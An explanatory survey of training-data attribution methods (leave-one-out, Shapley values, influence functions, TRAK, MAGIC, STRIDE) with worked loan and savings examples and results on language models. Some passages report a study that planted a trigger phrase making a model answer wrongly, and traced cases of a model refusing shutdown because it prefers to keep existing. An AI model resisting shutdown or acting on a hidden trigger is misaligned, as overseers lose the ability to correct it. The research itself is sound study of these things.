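In a *decision tree*, the training examples in a leaf determine its output. Ines's leaf contains Dora, Emil, Fay and Hana, who all repaid. Dora's record matters because the income threshold of 35 is halfway between her income and Carl's. Her vote in the leaf isn't needed, since the other three would give the same output without it. Carl's record also matters, although he isn't in the leaf. If he had earned 35 instead of 30, the threshold would be 37.5 and the tree would refuse Ines.

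Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a shortcut called LeafRefit, which calculates the effect of deleting a training example on a set of trees by updating the leaves and keeping the splits. It is exact if the deletion wouldn't have changed the splits. In Ines's case, it would give Dora an effect of zero, which is wrong if the bank retrains the tree.

We can list the examples that a learned clause entails, but removing one of them may or may not change the program. In the four-clause definition of grandparent, only the father-of-a-father clause entails that Jake is Harry's grandparent. Without that example, a system that prefers short programs would leave the clause out. If the system has invented p1, meaning "parent", one clause entails all four positive examples. Removing the Jake example then probably changes nothing, because the program with p1 has seven literals, while three separate clauses for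 the remaining examples would have nine.

The negative examples also affect the program, although no clause entails them. Either one rules out the candidate "X is the father or mother of anybody". If both were missing, the system could return that candidate, because it is shorter than the correct program and entails every positive example.

*Least squares* fits a line by minimizing the sum of the squared errors, and an exact formula gives the effect of deleting a training example. Suppose a bank predicts customers' savings from their years with the bank, using a line through zero. Four customers have been there for 1, 2, 2 and 4 years and have savings of 2, 4, 4 and 3 thousand dollars. To get the best slope, the bank multiplies each customer's years by their savings, adds the results, and divides by the sum of the squared years, which gives 30/25 = 1.2.

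The line predicts 4.8 for the four-year customer, so her *residual*, the true value minus the prediction, is −1.8. Her *leverage*, which measures how strongly her record pulls the line towards itself, is her squared years divided by the total, or 16/25 = 0.64. If the bank fitted the line without her, its error on her savings would be

residual / (1 − leverage) = −1.8 / 0.36 = −5

We can check this with the other three customers, who lie exactly on a line with a slope of 2. That line predicts savings of 8 for her, which is 5 more than her actual savings of 3. The formula also gives the new slope without fitting the line again: 1.2 − 4 × (−5)/25 = 2.

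The two-year customers have residuals of 1.6, nearly as large as the four-year customer's, but their leverage is only 0.16. Removing one of them changes the slope by 0.15, compared with 0.8 for her. A residual alone is a poor guide to influence because a record with high leverage pulls the line toward itself, which shrinks its residual. Influence functions approximate this kind of calculation for other models.

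A *support vector machine*, in its simplest form, separates two groups with the straight boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. On the loan table, it approves applicants for whom 0.8 × income − debt is above 17.5. Carl and Gus score 14, and Emil scores 21. Their three records lie on the edges of the gap and are called support vectors. Deleting any of the other five records does not move the boundary. Ines scores 19.6, so the machine approves her. If the bank deletes Emil's record, Dora's becomes a support vector, the threshold rises to 20.5, and the machine refuses Ines.

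| Model | Records it uses directly for Ines | Single deletions that reverse her approval |
|---|---|---|
| one nearest neighbour | Dora | Dora |
| three nearest neighbours | Dora, Carl, Emil | none |
| decision tree | Dora, Emil, Fay, Hana (her leaf) | Dora |
| support vector machine | Carl, Emil, Gus (support vectors) | Emil |

All four models learned from the same eight records, and all approve Ines. Which record made the difference therefore depends partly on the learning algorithm, so nobody could identify it from the data alone.

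### Copies and partners

When the bank's table contains a second copy of Dora's record, each copy has a leave-one-out effect of zero on the tree's decision about Ines, but removing both copies reverses the decision. *Absolute Shapley Value* (2020) argues against leave-one-out using a similar case with a support vector machine.

The opposite happens when a conclusion depends on two pieces of data together. To conclude that Jake is Ted's grandparent, a program needs both the fact that Jake is Alice's father and the fact that Alice is Ted's mother. Deleting either fact removes the conclusion. The table compares this case with two identical records, either of which is enough for a decision.

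| | Two copies, either is enough | Two facts, both necessary |
|---|---|---|
| leave-one-out effect of each | 0 | 1 |
| sum of the two effects | 0 | 2 |
| effect of removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Adding up leave-one-out effects gives too little credit to copies and too much to facts that depend on each other. Shapley values add up to the right total in both cases, but they are the same in both, so they don't show whether deleting one item would change anything. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe an *interaction index* that distinguishes the two cases. When there are only two training examples, the index is the value of having both, minus the value of each alone, plus the value of having neither. This gives −1 for the copies and +1 for the facts.

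One could instead look for the group of examples whose joint removal has the largest effect. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) notes that this is intractable in general because there are so many groups. A thousand examples contain about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten. Many methods therefore score examples one by one and take the ten highest, which ignores interactions between examples and can fill the list with near-copies of the same one.

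Copies also distort payments based on Shapley values. In the example with Dora, Carl and Emil, suppose Emil submits his record twice. Each copy gets 1/4, so his total rises from 1/3 to 1/2 even though he has added no information, while Dora's share falls from 5/6 to 3/4. A data market that paid by Shapley value would need some way to detect copies, and slightly altered ones would be hard to spot.

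### When training is random

All the calculations so far assume that the same data always produce the same model. But neural networks usually start from random weights and process the examples in random order, so two training runs can give different results. Suppose a network approves Ines in 70% of runs with Dora's record and 60% of runs without it. If the bank compares one run of each kind, it will find no difference 54% of the time. In 18% of comparisons, the record will seem to count against Ines. Even after 100 runs of each kind, the estimate of this ten-point effect has a standard error of nearly seven percentage points.

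Averaging over many runs therefore gives a better estimate, but it measures how Dora's record affects the training procedure in general, not how it affected the particular network that refused or approved Ines. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a method by Feldman and Zhang that trains many networks on random subsets of the data, then compares the networks trained with an example to those trained without it. The method needed 2,000 networks for one large image collection, far fewer than retraining once for each image would require, but its results also apply to the procedure rather than to any single network.

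Fixing the random seed, the number that determines all the random choices, makes the comparison repeatable, but the measured effect may hold only for that seed. That effect may be what matters for Ines's complaint, which is about the particular network that assessed her. A bank deciding whether to keep collecting records like Dora's should care about the average effect across seeds.

### Specifying the counterfactual

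*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that a score for a training example's influence has no definite meaning until one specifies the behaviour to explain, the change made to the example, and how the model would respond to that change. Methods often produce conflicting rankings of the training examples. Li and colleagues say this may be because the methods measure different things, whereas researchers commonly blame approximation errors.

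The loan tree supports this, since we can calculate everything about it exactly:

- **Behaviour.** Dora's record affects the decision about Ines and Carl's doesn't. But suppose we want to explain how far Ines is above the income threshold, which is 2. Without Dora she would be 0.5 below it, and without Carl 4.5 above it, so the two records have equal and opposite effects.
- **Change.** Deleting Carl's record leaves Ines approved, but raising his income to 35 gets her refused.
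- **Response.** Deleting Dora's record matters if the bank chooses the thresholds again, but not if it keeps them and only updates the leaves.

The result also depends on the unit of data. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists methods that trace behaviour to single words, examples, groups or whole data sets. If the bank removes data by customer instead of by row, both copies of Dora's record go at once and her effect reappears.

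Li and colleagues tested their argument on a simple model that classifies pictures of clothing. The model has a single best solution, so they could calculate most effects without approximations. They ranked training examples under different specifications and measured how closely the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Difference between the two rankings | Agreement |
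|---|---|
| effect on the loss, or on the correct class's lead over its strongest rival | 0.75 |
| effect on the loss, or on the correct class's raw score | 0.41 |
| deleting an example, or giving it extra weight | 0.77 to 0.98, depending on the weight |
| one small training step, or complete retraining | 0.04 |

The last figure is less certain than the others because the ranking for complete retraining came from a formula for very small changes. Still, the middle rows alone show that better calculations wouldn't make all methods agree.

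The choice of which behaviour to trace also made a big difference for a language model. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on science questions, some with wrong answers and others with explanations copied from other questions. Scoring examples by their effect on the model's answer worked well for finding the wrong answers but much less well for finding the bad explanations, and scoring them by their effect on its explanation did the reverse. In another test, they taught the model to give a wrong answer when a certain phrase appeared in a certain context. Removing the 10% of examples with the highest scores for their effect on the answer, then retraining, cut the phrase's success rate in triggering the wrong answer from 81% to 5%. Scoring by effect on the explanation identified the harmful examples no better than chance.

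Li and colleagues also try to include resemblance in their framework. They show that a similarity score equals the effect of one training step with a specially constructed loss that ignores the example's label. The mathematics is correct, but nobody trains models this way, so it gives little reason to treat similar examples as causes. Their own results show the danger of doing so, since two similarity measures were close to chance at finding wrongly labelled pictures. This is unsurprising because a picture of a cat looks the same whether it is labelled "cat" or "dog".

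Tracing a decision requires specifying a change to the training data, and the practical question often determines which change. If Dora asks the bank to delete her data, the bank needs to know what happens when it retrains without any of her records. If it discovers a typing error in Carl's income, it needs to compare the model with one trained on the corrected figure. Carl's leave-one-out effect of zero would be misleading in that case.

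## Estimating influence in deep networks

Retraining a large network once for every training example would take too much compute, so researchers estimate the results instead. The best estimates are now almost perfect for fine-tuning (training an existing model further on a smaller data set) and for short stretches of training. They are only a little better than guessing for pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text.

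### The influence function

The *influence function* estimates how an output would change if an example's weight in training changed slightly. It uses two quantities from calculus. The *gradient* of a loss is how steeply the loss rises as each parameter increases. The *Hessian* is how quickly those slopes change, in other words the loss's curvature. The derivation, which Deng and colleagues set out in their survey, has four steps:

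1. Give one example extra weight ε, so that training minimises L(θ) + ε ℓ(θ). Here θ stands for the parameters, L is the total training loss and ℓ is the loss on that example. When ε is 0 this is the original training, and when ε is −1 the example disappears.
2. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the new parameters satisfy ∇L(θ) + ε ∇ℓ(θ) = 0, where ∇ means "gradient of".
3. Near the trained parameters θ̂, ∇L(θ) is roughly H(θ − θ̂), where H is the Hessian, because ∇L is zero at θ̂ and H is its rate of change. If we also treat ∇ℓ as constant, the parameters move by about −ε H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ̂).
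4. Set ε to −1, and multiply by the gradient of the output *f* that we want to explain (the *query*).

The result is

change in *f* when the example goes ≈ ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ̂)

The line that predicts customers' savings from their years with the bank has a single parameter, its slope, which is 1.2. The loss is half the squared error. The four-year customer has savings of 3 and a prediction of 4.8, so the gradient of her loss is 1.8 × 4 = 7.2. The Hessian is the sum of the squared years, 25. The formula predicts that removing her raises the slope by 7.2/25 = 0.288. If the query is the prediction for a three-year customer, its gradient is 3, so the prediction should rise by 3 × 0.288 ≈ 0.86.

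Retraining without her raises the slope by 0.8. The formula gets the direction right but predicts only 36% of the increase, because it divides 7.2 by the old curvature of 25. Without her the curvature is 9, and dividing by that gives exactly 0.8. Removing one customer among thousands would hardly change the curvature, so the error would usually be negligible.

### What goes wrong in deep networks

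The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum, that the Hessian has an inverse, and that the change is small. Deep networks can violate all three assumptions.

Developers often stop training a network before it reaches a minimum, to save computation or to help it handle new inputs. The formula then doesn't account for the effect of finishing training, which can be larger than the effect of removing an example.

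A Hessian has no inverse if the loss is flat in some direction. Suppose the savings model multiplied the years by two weights instead of one. Weights of 1 and 1.2 would give the same predictions as weights of 2 and 0.6, or any other pair with the same product, so the loss would be flat in one direction and the formula would divide by a curvature of zero. Networks with millions of spare parameters have many such directions. Curvature can also be negative in a network that isn't at a minimum.

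The usual remedy is *damping*, which adds a constant to the curvature in every direction. If a training example's gradient is 1 in each of two directions, with curvatures of 25 and 0.001, the formula gives parameter changes of 0.04 and 1,000. Adding 1 to both curvatures reduces these changes to 0.038 and about 1. The estimates therefore depend on the constant, and Deng and colleagues cite evidence that too small a value makes them much less accurate. Researchers also replace the Hessian with the *Gauss–Newton matrix*, a related measure of curvature that is never negative for the usual losses.

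The third assumption fails when an example has high leverage, like the four-year customer, or when somebody removes many examples at once.

Another problem is that examples the model already fits well have gradients close to zero, so they get almost no influence. If the bank deletes the four-year customer, the other three lie exactly on the new line. Each then has an influence of zero, although together they determine the slope.

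### From leave-one-out to a different question

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied influence functions, a method from robust statistics, to small neural networks. They acknowledged that the theory breaks down for deep learning models, but argued that the estimates could still help people debug models and find errors in data. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks, often wrong for ResNet-50, a deep image classifier, and very imprecise on ImageNet, a large image collection. Accuracy also depended on the network's width, the training settings and the choice of test image. The cause of this fragility was unclear, so Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, re-examined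 both the experiments and how researchers validate the estimates.

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) argues instead that the damped formula with the Gauss–Newton matrix is poor at predicting the effect of retraining without an example. It is good at estimating how the model would change if we stopped fitting that example while keeping the parameters and the outputs on the training data close to their current values. Bae and colleagues call this change the *proximal Bregman response function*. "Bregman" refers to the measure of how far the outputs have moved. For squared error, it is half the squared difference between the old and new outputs, whatever the correct value is.

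Suppose the bank stops training the savings model early, at a slope of 1, and wants to know the effect of removing one of the two-year customers.

| Calculation | Slope |
|---|---|
| model as it stands | 1.00 |
| influence function's estimate without her | 0.84 |
| retraining to the minimum without her | 1.05 |
| dropping her while keeping predictions close to the current ones | 0.81 |

The formula mispredicts the effect of retraining, even its direction, because finishing the training raises the slope more than removing her lowers it. But it nearly answers the new question. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) explain in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that this interpretation doesn't require the network to have reached a minimum. *Steering by Influence* (2026) likewise treats the damped formula as an exact influence on a different quantity rather than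 a bad approximation.

A developer who plans to delete data and retrain needs the 1.05 figure. An auditor who wants to know which examples the current model relies on may reasonably prefer the other answer, but shouldn't describe it as the effect of leaving an example out.

### Fitting the calculation into memory

A network with a billion parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, too many to store. *K-FAC* shrinks it by ignoring interactions between layers and simplifying each layer's part of the matrix. A weight's gradient is its input multiplied by the error signal passed back from the layer's output. K-FAC treats inputs and error signals as independent, so it needs only one matrix for each. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this means two million numbers instead of a trillion. *EK-FAC* keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but remeasures the curvature along each one, which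 adds a million numbers for this layer and improves the approximation.

*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses EK-FAC to trace a fine-tuned model's answers back to its pretraining data. The method assumes that fine-tuning leaves the parameters near their pretrained values, and it corrects for curvature once for each training phase. To save time, it scores only pretraining texts that resemble the query, so it would miss any text that influenced the answer without resembling the query.

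Storing the examples' gradients is another problem. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) reports that one gradient takes 16 GB for a model with 8 billion parameters, so a million would take 16 petabytes. Their method picks the directions that preserve most of the information and stores the gradient's sign in each as one bit, along with an average size for each part of the network. For instance, the values 0.9, −1.1 and 1.0 would become "plus, minus, plus" and an average size of 1.0. For a model with 32 billion parameters, this cuts the storage per example from 62.4 GB to about 116 KB.

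On GPT-2, the compressed gradients predicted the results of retraining better than those from earlier compression methods that used 16 times as much space. Retraining the larger models, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters, would have taken too much compute, so Heo and colleagues checked only whether the compressed scores ranked examples as EK-FAC does. On GPT-2, scores that agreed more closely with EK-FAC generally predicted retraining better, but it is unknown whether EK-FAC itself predicts retraining well at 32 billion parameters.

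In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid inverting the Hessian by sampling many parameter settings near the trained ones and measuring how an example's loss and the query vary together. In the savings model, if we draw slopes from a bell curve centered on 1.2 with a variance of 1/25, the covariance between the slope and the four-year customer's loss is 0.288, the same as the influence function's estimate. Kreer and colleagues say the method is currently limited to models of about 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens of data, and they list the choice of sampling settings as an open problem.

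### How to test an estimate

Most researchers now test attribution methods with the *linear datamodeling score*. They remove a random part of the training data, often 1%, retrain the model and measure its loss on the query. They repeat this for many random subsets and compare the measured losses with those the method predicted. The score is the rank correlation between the two, so 1 means that the method put the retrained models in exactly the right order and 0 means no relation. In this invented example, the score is 0.8:

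| Retrained model | Predicted loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| B | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| C | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| D | 1.9 | 2.5 |

All four predictions are much too low, but only the order of C and D lowers the method's score. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the predicted losses are accurate.

If the losses follow bell curves, a method with a score of 0.17 correctly predicts which of two retrained models will have the higher loss about 56% of the time. A score of 0.4 raises this to about 64%, and a score of 0.96 to about 91%.

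*Datamodels* (Ilyas et al., 2022) fits a regression that predicts a model's loss on the query based on which examples were in its training set. Each example's coefficient is its estimated influence. The method needs no assumptions about curvature, but it requires retraining a great many models on different subsets of the data. With 50,000 training examples there are 50,000 coefficients to estimate, so a few hundred models are enough only if most examples have almost no effect.

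*TRAK*, from 2023, presents a method that is related to the influence function but requires less computation. It treats the network as a linear model of its own gradients, compresses the gradients with random projections, and averages the results over several trained networks.

### Following the training run

*TracIn* (2020) estimates an example's influence from the training process, which methods that use only the finished network ignore. It adds up how much each training step on the example reduced the model's loss on the query. It estimates each reduction by multiplying the learning rate, which sets the size of a training step, by the dot product of the example's gradient and the query's gradient. In practice, researchers calculate this at a few saved checkpoints.

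TracIn doesn't account for later steps undoing earlier pushes. Suppose the bank trains the savings model from a slope of 0 with a learning rate of 0.01, using all four customers at every step. The four-year customer first pushes the slope up by 0.12, since a slope of 0 predicts no savings. Later she pushes it down by 0.072 at every step, while the other three together push it up by the same amount. After 100 steps her pushes add up to −6.4, but the slope has hardly changed since step 20, and including her in the training data lowers it by only 0.8.

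We can correct for this by calculating how much of each push remains at the end of training. In this model, every later step shrinks a push by a quarter. After this correction, her pushes add up to −0.288, which matches the influence function. The two methods agree because training has reached the minimum, but tracking the pushes also works if training stops earlier.

SOURCE, a method from 2024, approximates this calculation by dividing training into a few segments and treating the curvature as constant within each. *MAGIC* calculates it exactly. It starts from the query's gradient at the end of training and works backward through every step, recording how much each example in that step contributed and updating the gradient to account for the step's effect. The result is the derivative of the query with respect to every example's weight.

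The drawback is that each query needs its own pass back through training.

| Method | Main cost | Cost of another query |
|---|---|---|
| datamodels | retraining many models | small |
| influence function with EK-FAC | estimating curvature, plus a gradient for every example | small if the gradients are stored |
| TRAK | a gradient for every example in several models | small |
| MAGIC | 3 to 5 times the cost of training | the same again |

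For one query on a small image classifier, MAGIC took about 15 minutes on one graphics card, and TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. With hundreds of queries, MAGIC is slower than both. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation by sending weighted combinations of queries back through training together. If two queries depend on the data in nearly the same way, one pass can be enough for both. They tested this on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters, and report better estimates than existing methods for the same number of passes.

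### Good scores for fine-tuning, poor ones for pretraining

The table gives linear datamodeling scores from three papers. The scores are only roughly comparable because the papers used different data and removed different amounts of it.

| Model and training | Newer method | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| small image classifier, whole run | MAGIC: 0.96 | best of TRAK and EK-FAC: 0.25 |
| Gemma-2B, fine-tuning | MAGIC: 0.97 | TRAK and EK-FAC: about 0 |
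| language model, 152 million parameters, 100 steps | MAGIC: 0.86 to 0.99 | gradient similarity at one checkpoint: near 0 |
| language model, 86 million parameters, whole run | MAGIC with clipping: 0.17 to 0.22 | – |
| language models, 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, pretraining | STRIDE: 0.16 to 0.18 | LoGRA, a compressed influence function: 0.11 to 0.13 |
| Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), fine-tuning on four data sets | STRIDE: 0.16 to 0.40 | TracIn: 0.09 to 0.15 |

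MAGIC achieved near-perfect scores, but its Gemma test covered only fine-tuning of a small set of added parameters, so it doesn't show which pretraining texts mattered. The method also requires *smooth* training, in which a small change in an example's weight changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth. One workaround is to start the analysis from the network as it stands after a few hundred steps, but the method then can't account for data used before that.

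Influence is much harder to estimate over longer training runs. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic, then applied MAGIC to a run of 30,518 steps. In the savings model a push shrinks at every later step, but here the gradient that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Over the whole run it grew by a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, too large for the computer's number format, and 45% of the scores overflowed. Clipping the gradient kept the scores finite, but they predicted the results of retraining no better than chance could explain. Over stretches of 100 steps, the scores predicted them very well. In the smaller model, one stretch of 400 steps scored −0.08, but it also used fewer examples per step, so its length may not be the only reason for the low score. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*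 (2026) likewise finds that the learning rate and the length of the run determine much of the error in related methods.

*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) estimates influence without retraining the model. Dagli and colleagues sort the training examples into overlapping random groups and learn a small adjustment for each group, which changes the model's outputs as extra training on that group might. They run the query with each adjustment and look for a short list of examples that explains the model's responses. In their largest setting, 1,000 groups cover about 11.4 million examples, so the method works only if a few examples account for most of the effect. They fit each adjustment to the examples in its group without training any model on that group, although they present the adjustments as grounded in retraining.

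STRIDE took 9.9 hours for the largest model, compared with an estimated 52 hours for LoGRA. It had the highest scores for pretraining, but a score of 0.17 is still weak. Dagli and colleagues also trace individual answers from larger models. They link one refusal to be shut down to legal advice about US government shutdowns. Because the scores for smaller models are so low, such a link is at most a hypothesis.

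### One run or the average run

*MAGIC* estimates effects for one fixed random seed, whereas the earlier methods are meant to predict the average over many runs, so comparing their scores puts the earlier methods at somewhat of a disadvantage.

Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers (the rules for updating the weights). The rankings of individual blocks were almost uncorrelated between runs (−0.01 to 0.09), so a block that helped in one run was about as likely as any other to help in the next. A list of the ten most influential texts may therefore be correct for one model but useless for choosing data for the next one.

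Mlodozeniec and colleagues proposed in 2025 that attribution should predict how the whole distribution of outputs over training runs depends on the data, not only the average. A training example could leave a network's average score for Ines unchanged while making her score much higher in some runs and much lower in others. They also showed that influence functions are a limiting case of this approach, and that this result doesn't require a convex loss. This may help explain why influence functions work better in deep networks than the original theory suggests.

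### Single examples and groups

The linear datamodeling score tests predictions about groups of training examples. For the small image classifier, removing 1% of the data removes 500 pictures, and MAGIC predicts the effect by adding up their individual scores. Chen and colleagues show that, if effects add up, the linear datamodeling score is close to the correlation between a method's scores for individual examples and the exact scores. A score of 0.96 is therefore good indirect evidence that the scores for single examples are accurate. It is weaker evidence for the few highest-scoring examples, because they have little effect on the correlation.

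Adding up influence scores works less well for larger groups. Removing both two-year customers from the fully trained savings model lowers its slope by 0.38, but their scores add up to only 0.26 because the formula leaves out the drop in curvature when both are removed. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds a correction for such effects, which improved predictions for linear models. MAGIC's accuracy scores also fall as the share of removed data rises from 1% to 20%.

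For large groups, however, one can often measure the effect directly by retraining without them. Lee and colleagues did this with four kinds of arithmetic text, starting from a partly trained model. After they removed the worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of data at random. It solved 126 after they removed isolated facts such as "88 × 2 = 176". These two kinds of text also stood out in MAGIC's scores across different seeds, but they were two to three times as common as expected among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. The scores showed that the model was sensitive to worked examples, but it took the deletion to establish that it couldn't learn the task without them.

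## What tracing shows about language models

Researchers have traced outputs of language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Their results suggest that most behaviour comes from many texts rather than a few. In tests that removed the suspected texts and retrained the model, some traces performed well and others poorly.

### Influence in a 52-billion-parameter model

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to compare models of different sizes. In one example, a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and it refuses because it would "prefer to continue existing and learning". For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential texts shared short phrases with this conversation but had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican churches in the American colonies, which had "grown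 accustomed to existing" under their own authority.

For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top texts shared a theme with the conversation but few words. In one, a spaceship's computer called Hal is sorry that the crew has to leave. In another, a man is close to dying of thirst in a desert. These matches are more plausible than STRIDE's link to legal advice about government shutdowns.

Tracing does not show that the model refused because it had read about Hal. The influence scores roughly follow a power law, so a few texts score far higher than the rest, but the total influence is spread over many texts. For example, suppose there are a million texts and the score of the text ranked *r* is proportional to 1/√*r*. The top text then scores 1,000 times as high as the last, but the top ten together account for only 0.25% of the total.

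Nobody retrained the model without the Hal text, either. Grosse and colleagues instead checked their estimates against the proximal Bregman response function, which keeps the model close to its current state. They searched only a fraction of the pretraining data and left the attention layers out of their estimates. They also traced the answer through the pretrained model, although a fine-tuned assistant had written it. So their examples are better evidence of the kind of text that influences larger models than of which texts caused this answer.

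They also found that a text's influence on the answer falls almost to zero when its key phrases come in the opposite order from those in the query, even if the text states the right fact.

### A text that states a fact may not be its source

Facts are a convenient test for tracing because anyone can check whether a text states them. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025) introduced TrackStar, an influence method for pretraining data that uses compressed gradients. It was worse at finding texts that state a fact than BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites this result along with one by Ruis and colleagues (2025), who applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. In their study, texts supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.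 For reasoning questions, Ruis and colleagues emphasise documents that demonstrate a procedure, such as how to solve a type of equation, rather than documents that contain the answer.

These results don't prove that the influence scores were wrong, since a text can support an answer without having influenced it. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) measured effects on the model instead. They trained a small model on Wikipedia abstracts, had it write sentences, and then gave it one more training step on the texts each method ranked highest. Training on BM25's top ten texts changed the probability of the sentence by 57% on average. TrackStar's top ten changed it by 9%, the same as random texts, although the study used a simplified version of TrackStar.

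Their own method, DABGO, reached 78%. It makes two versions of the model, one trained slightly towards the sentence and one slightly away from it, then picks the training texts whose loss differs most between them. For a model trained on old books, where style matters more than facts, DABGO's choices had more than three times the effect of BM25's. However, this test favours texts that resemble the sentence, because extra training on a similar text makes the sentence more likely whether or not the model originally learned it from that text. Berdoz and colleagues also retrained without the top texts for just four sentences, and removing DABGO's choices hurt most.

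OLMoTrace, a tool from 2025, searches a model's training data for passages that match its output word for word, rather than estimating influence. A match can suggest that the model copied a sentence, or help someone check a claim, but it doesn't show that the passage caused the output. If a model writes "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" and the same words occur in one training article, it could still have learned the fact from thousands of texts that put it differently, in which case deleting the article wouldn't change the output.

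### Testing traces by removing the sentences

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence scores in three steps:

1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and find the training sentences that have it.
2. Train one model on all the data and another without those sentences. Keep the test questions that only the first model gets right.
3. Check whether influence methods rank the removed sentences highest for those questions.

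The models were of the GPT-2 type and were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The grammar questions compare a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Three influence methods ranked about five million training sentences by how much more each one influenced the correct sentence than the incorrect one. The table shows what share of the top ten training sentences had the property, using the best influence method in each case.

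| Property | Influence methods | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| "there" with a quantifier ("There are few cars") | 86% | lower |
| word order in questions ("Which girls ran?") | at most 51% | about the same |
| words that need a negation ("I'm not playing anymore") | at most 51% | lower |
| reflexives ("The boy hurt himself") | 30% | 100% |
| facts, model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text | 35% | lower |
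| facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 26% | lower |

K-FAC was best on all four constructions and TrackStar was best on facts. Plain gradient similarity was the weakest throughout.

BM25 is perfect on reflexives because searching for the word "himself" is enough. It does poorly on facts partly because the test compares the correct sentence with an incorrect one. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so BM25 doesn't score sentences higher for also mentioning Paris. It did much better when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by the correct statement alone. That test is also more realistic, since someone tracing an output usually has only the output. The influence methods didn't need the incorrect sentence for facts, questions or "there", but they did for reflexives and words like "anymore".

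Many of the other sentences in the top ten were related to the property. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, and 19% mentioned both. A sentence that mentions only Paris could still affect the answer, because it makes "Paris" more likely in general. The retraining shows that the removed sentences were necessary as a group, but it doesn't rule out effects from the others, so a precision of 35% doesn't mean that 65% of the trace is wrong. Some of the trace probably is wrong, though. About 22% of the sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which the researchers attribute to how they scaled the scores.

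Removing sentences reduced grammatical accuracy on words like "anymore" from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On facts with enough support in the training data, accuracy fell only from 18.8% to 15.1% for the model trained on general text and from 20.5% to 17.3% for the Wikipedia model.

These small drops are the net result of larger losses and gains. The general-text model answered correctly on about 113 of the 601 supported facts. Without the supporting sentences, it got 52 of these wrong but got about 30 others right, in some cases because a wrong answer had become less likely. For instance, removing sentences about Warsaw could make "Prague" the top answer for the capital of the Czech Republic.

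The model still got more than half of the 113 facts right after the sentences that mention both names were removed. The filter may have missed some of those sentences, and the model may have guessed from related facts or from how common each answer is. But if the filter worked, the model did not need the sentences that a search for the fact would return to get it right.

Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models, each with only one random seed. Rankings of individual texts can change completely from one seed to another, so other runs might give different figures.

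### Evidence in a few words

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated why influence methods miss relevant texts. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on documents containing invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns a certain value, so the model could have learned these facts only from those documents. They then varied one feature of the data at a time.

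As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of the right documents that TRAK found fell from about 90% to less than 10%, and EK-FAC's share fell from 70% to 45%. When Yu and colleagues added distractors, documents with the same wording as the test questions but about other functions, TRAK found almost none of the right documents. BM25 did well throughout because each function had a unique name.

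One cause is that influence methods average over a whole document, while only a few of its tokens express the fact. Suppose five of a relevant document's 200 tokens score 4 and the rest score 0. Its average is 0.1, so it ranks below an irrelevant document in which every token scores 0.2. If we compare only the five highest scores in each document, the relevant one ranks higher, because its scores are 4 and the other's are 0.2.

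The standard loss adds to the problem because its gradient for each token includes the factor 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct token. Tokens that state a well-learned fact therefore have gradients close to zero. Yu and colleagues remove the factor by replacing the loss with the negative log-odds, −log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and then average only the highest-scoring tokens. In one test of plain gradient similarity, the share of right documents found was 1% with the standard method, 30% with top-ten averaging alone, 35% with the new loss alone and 100% with both.

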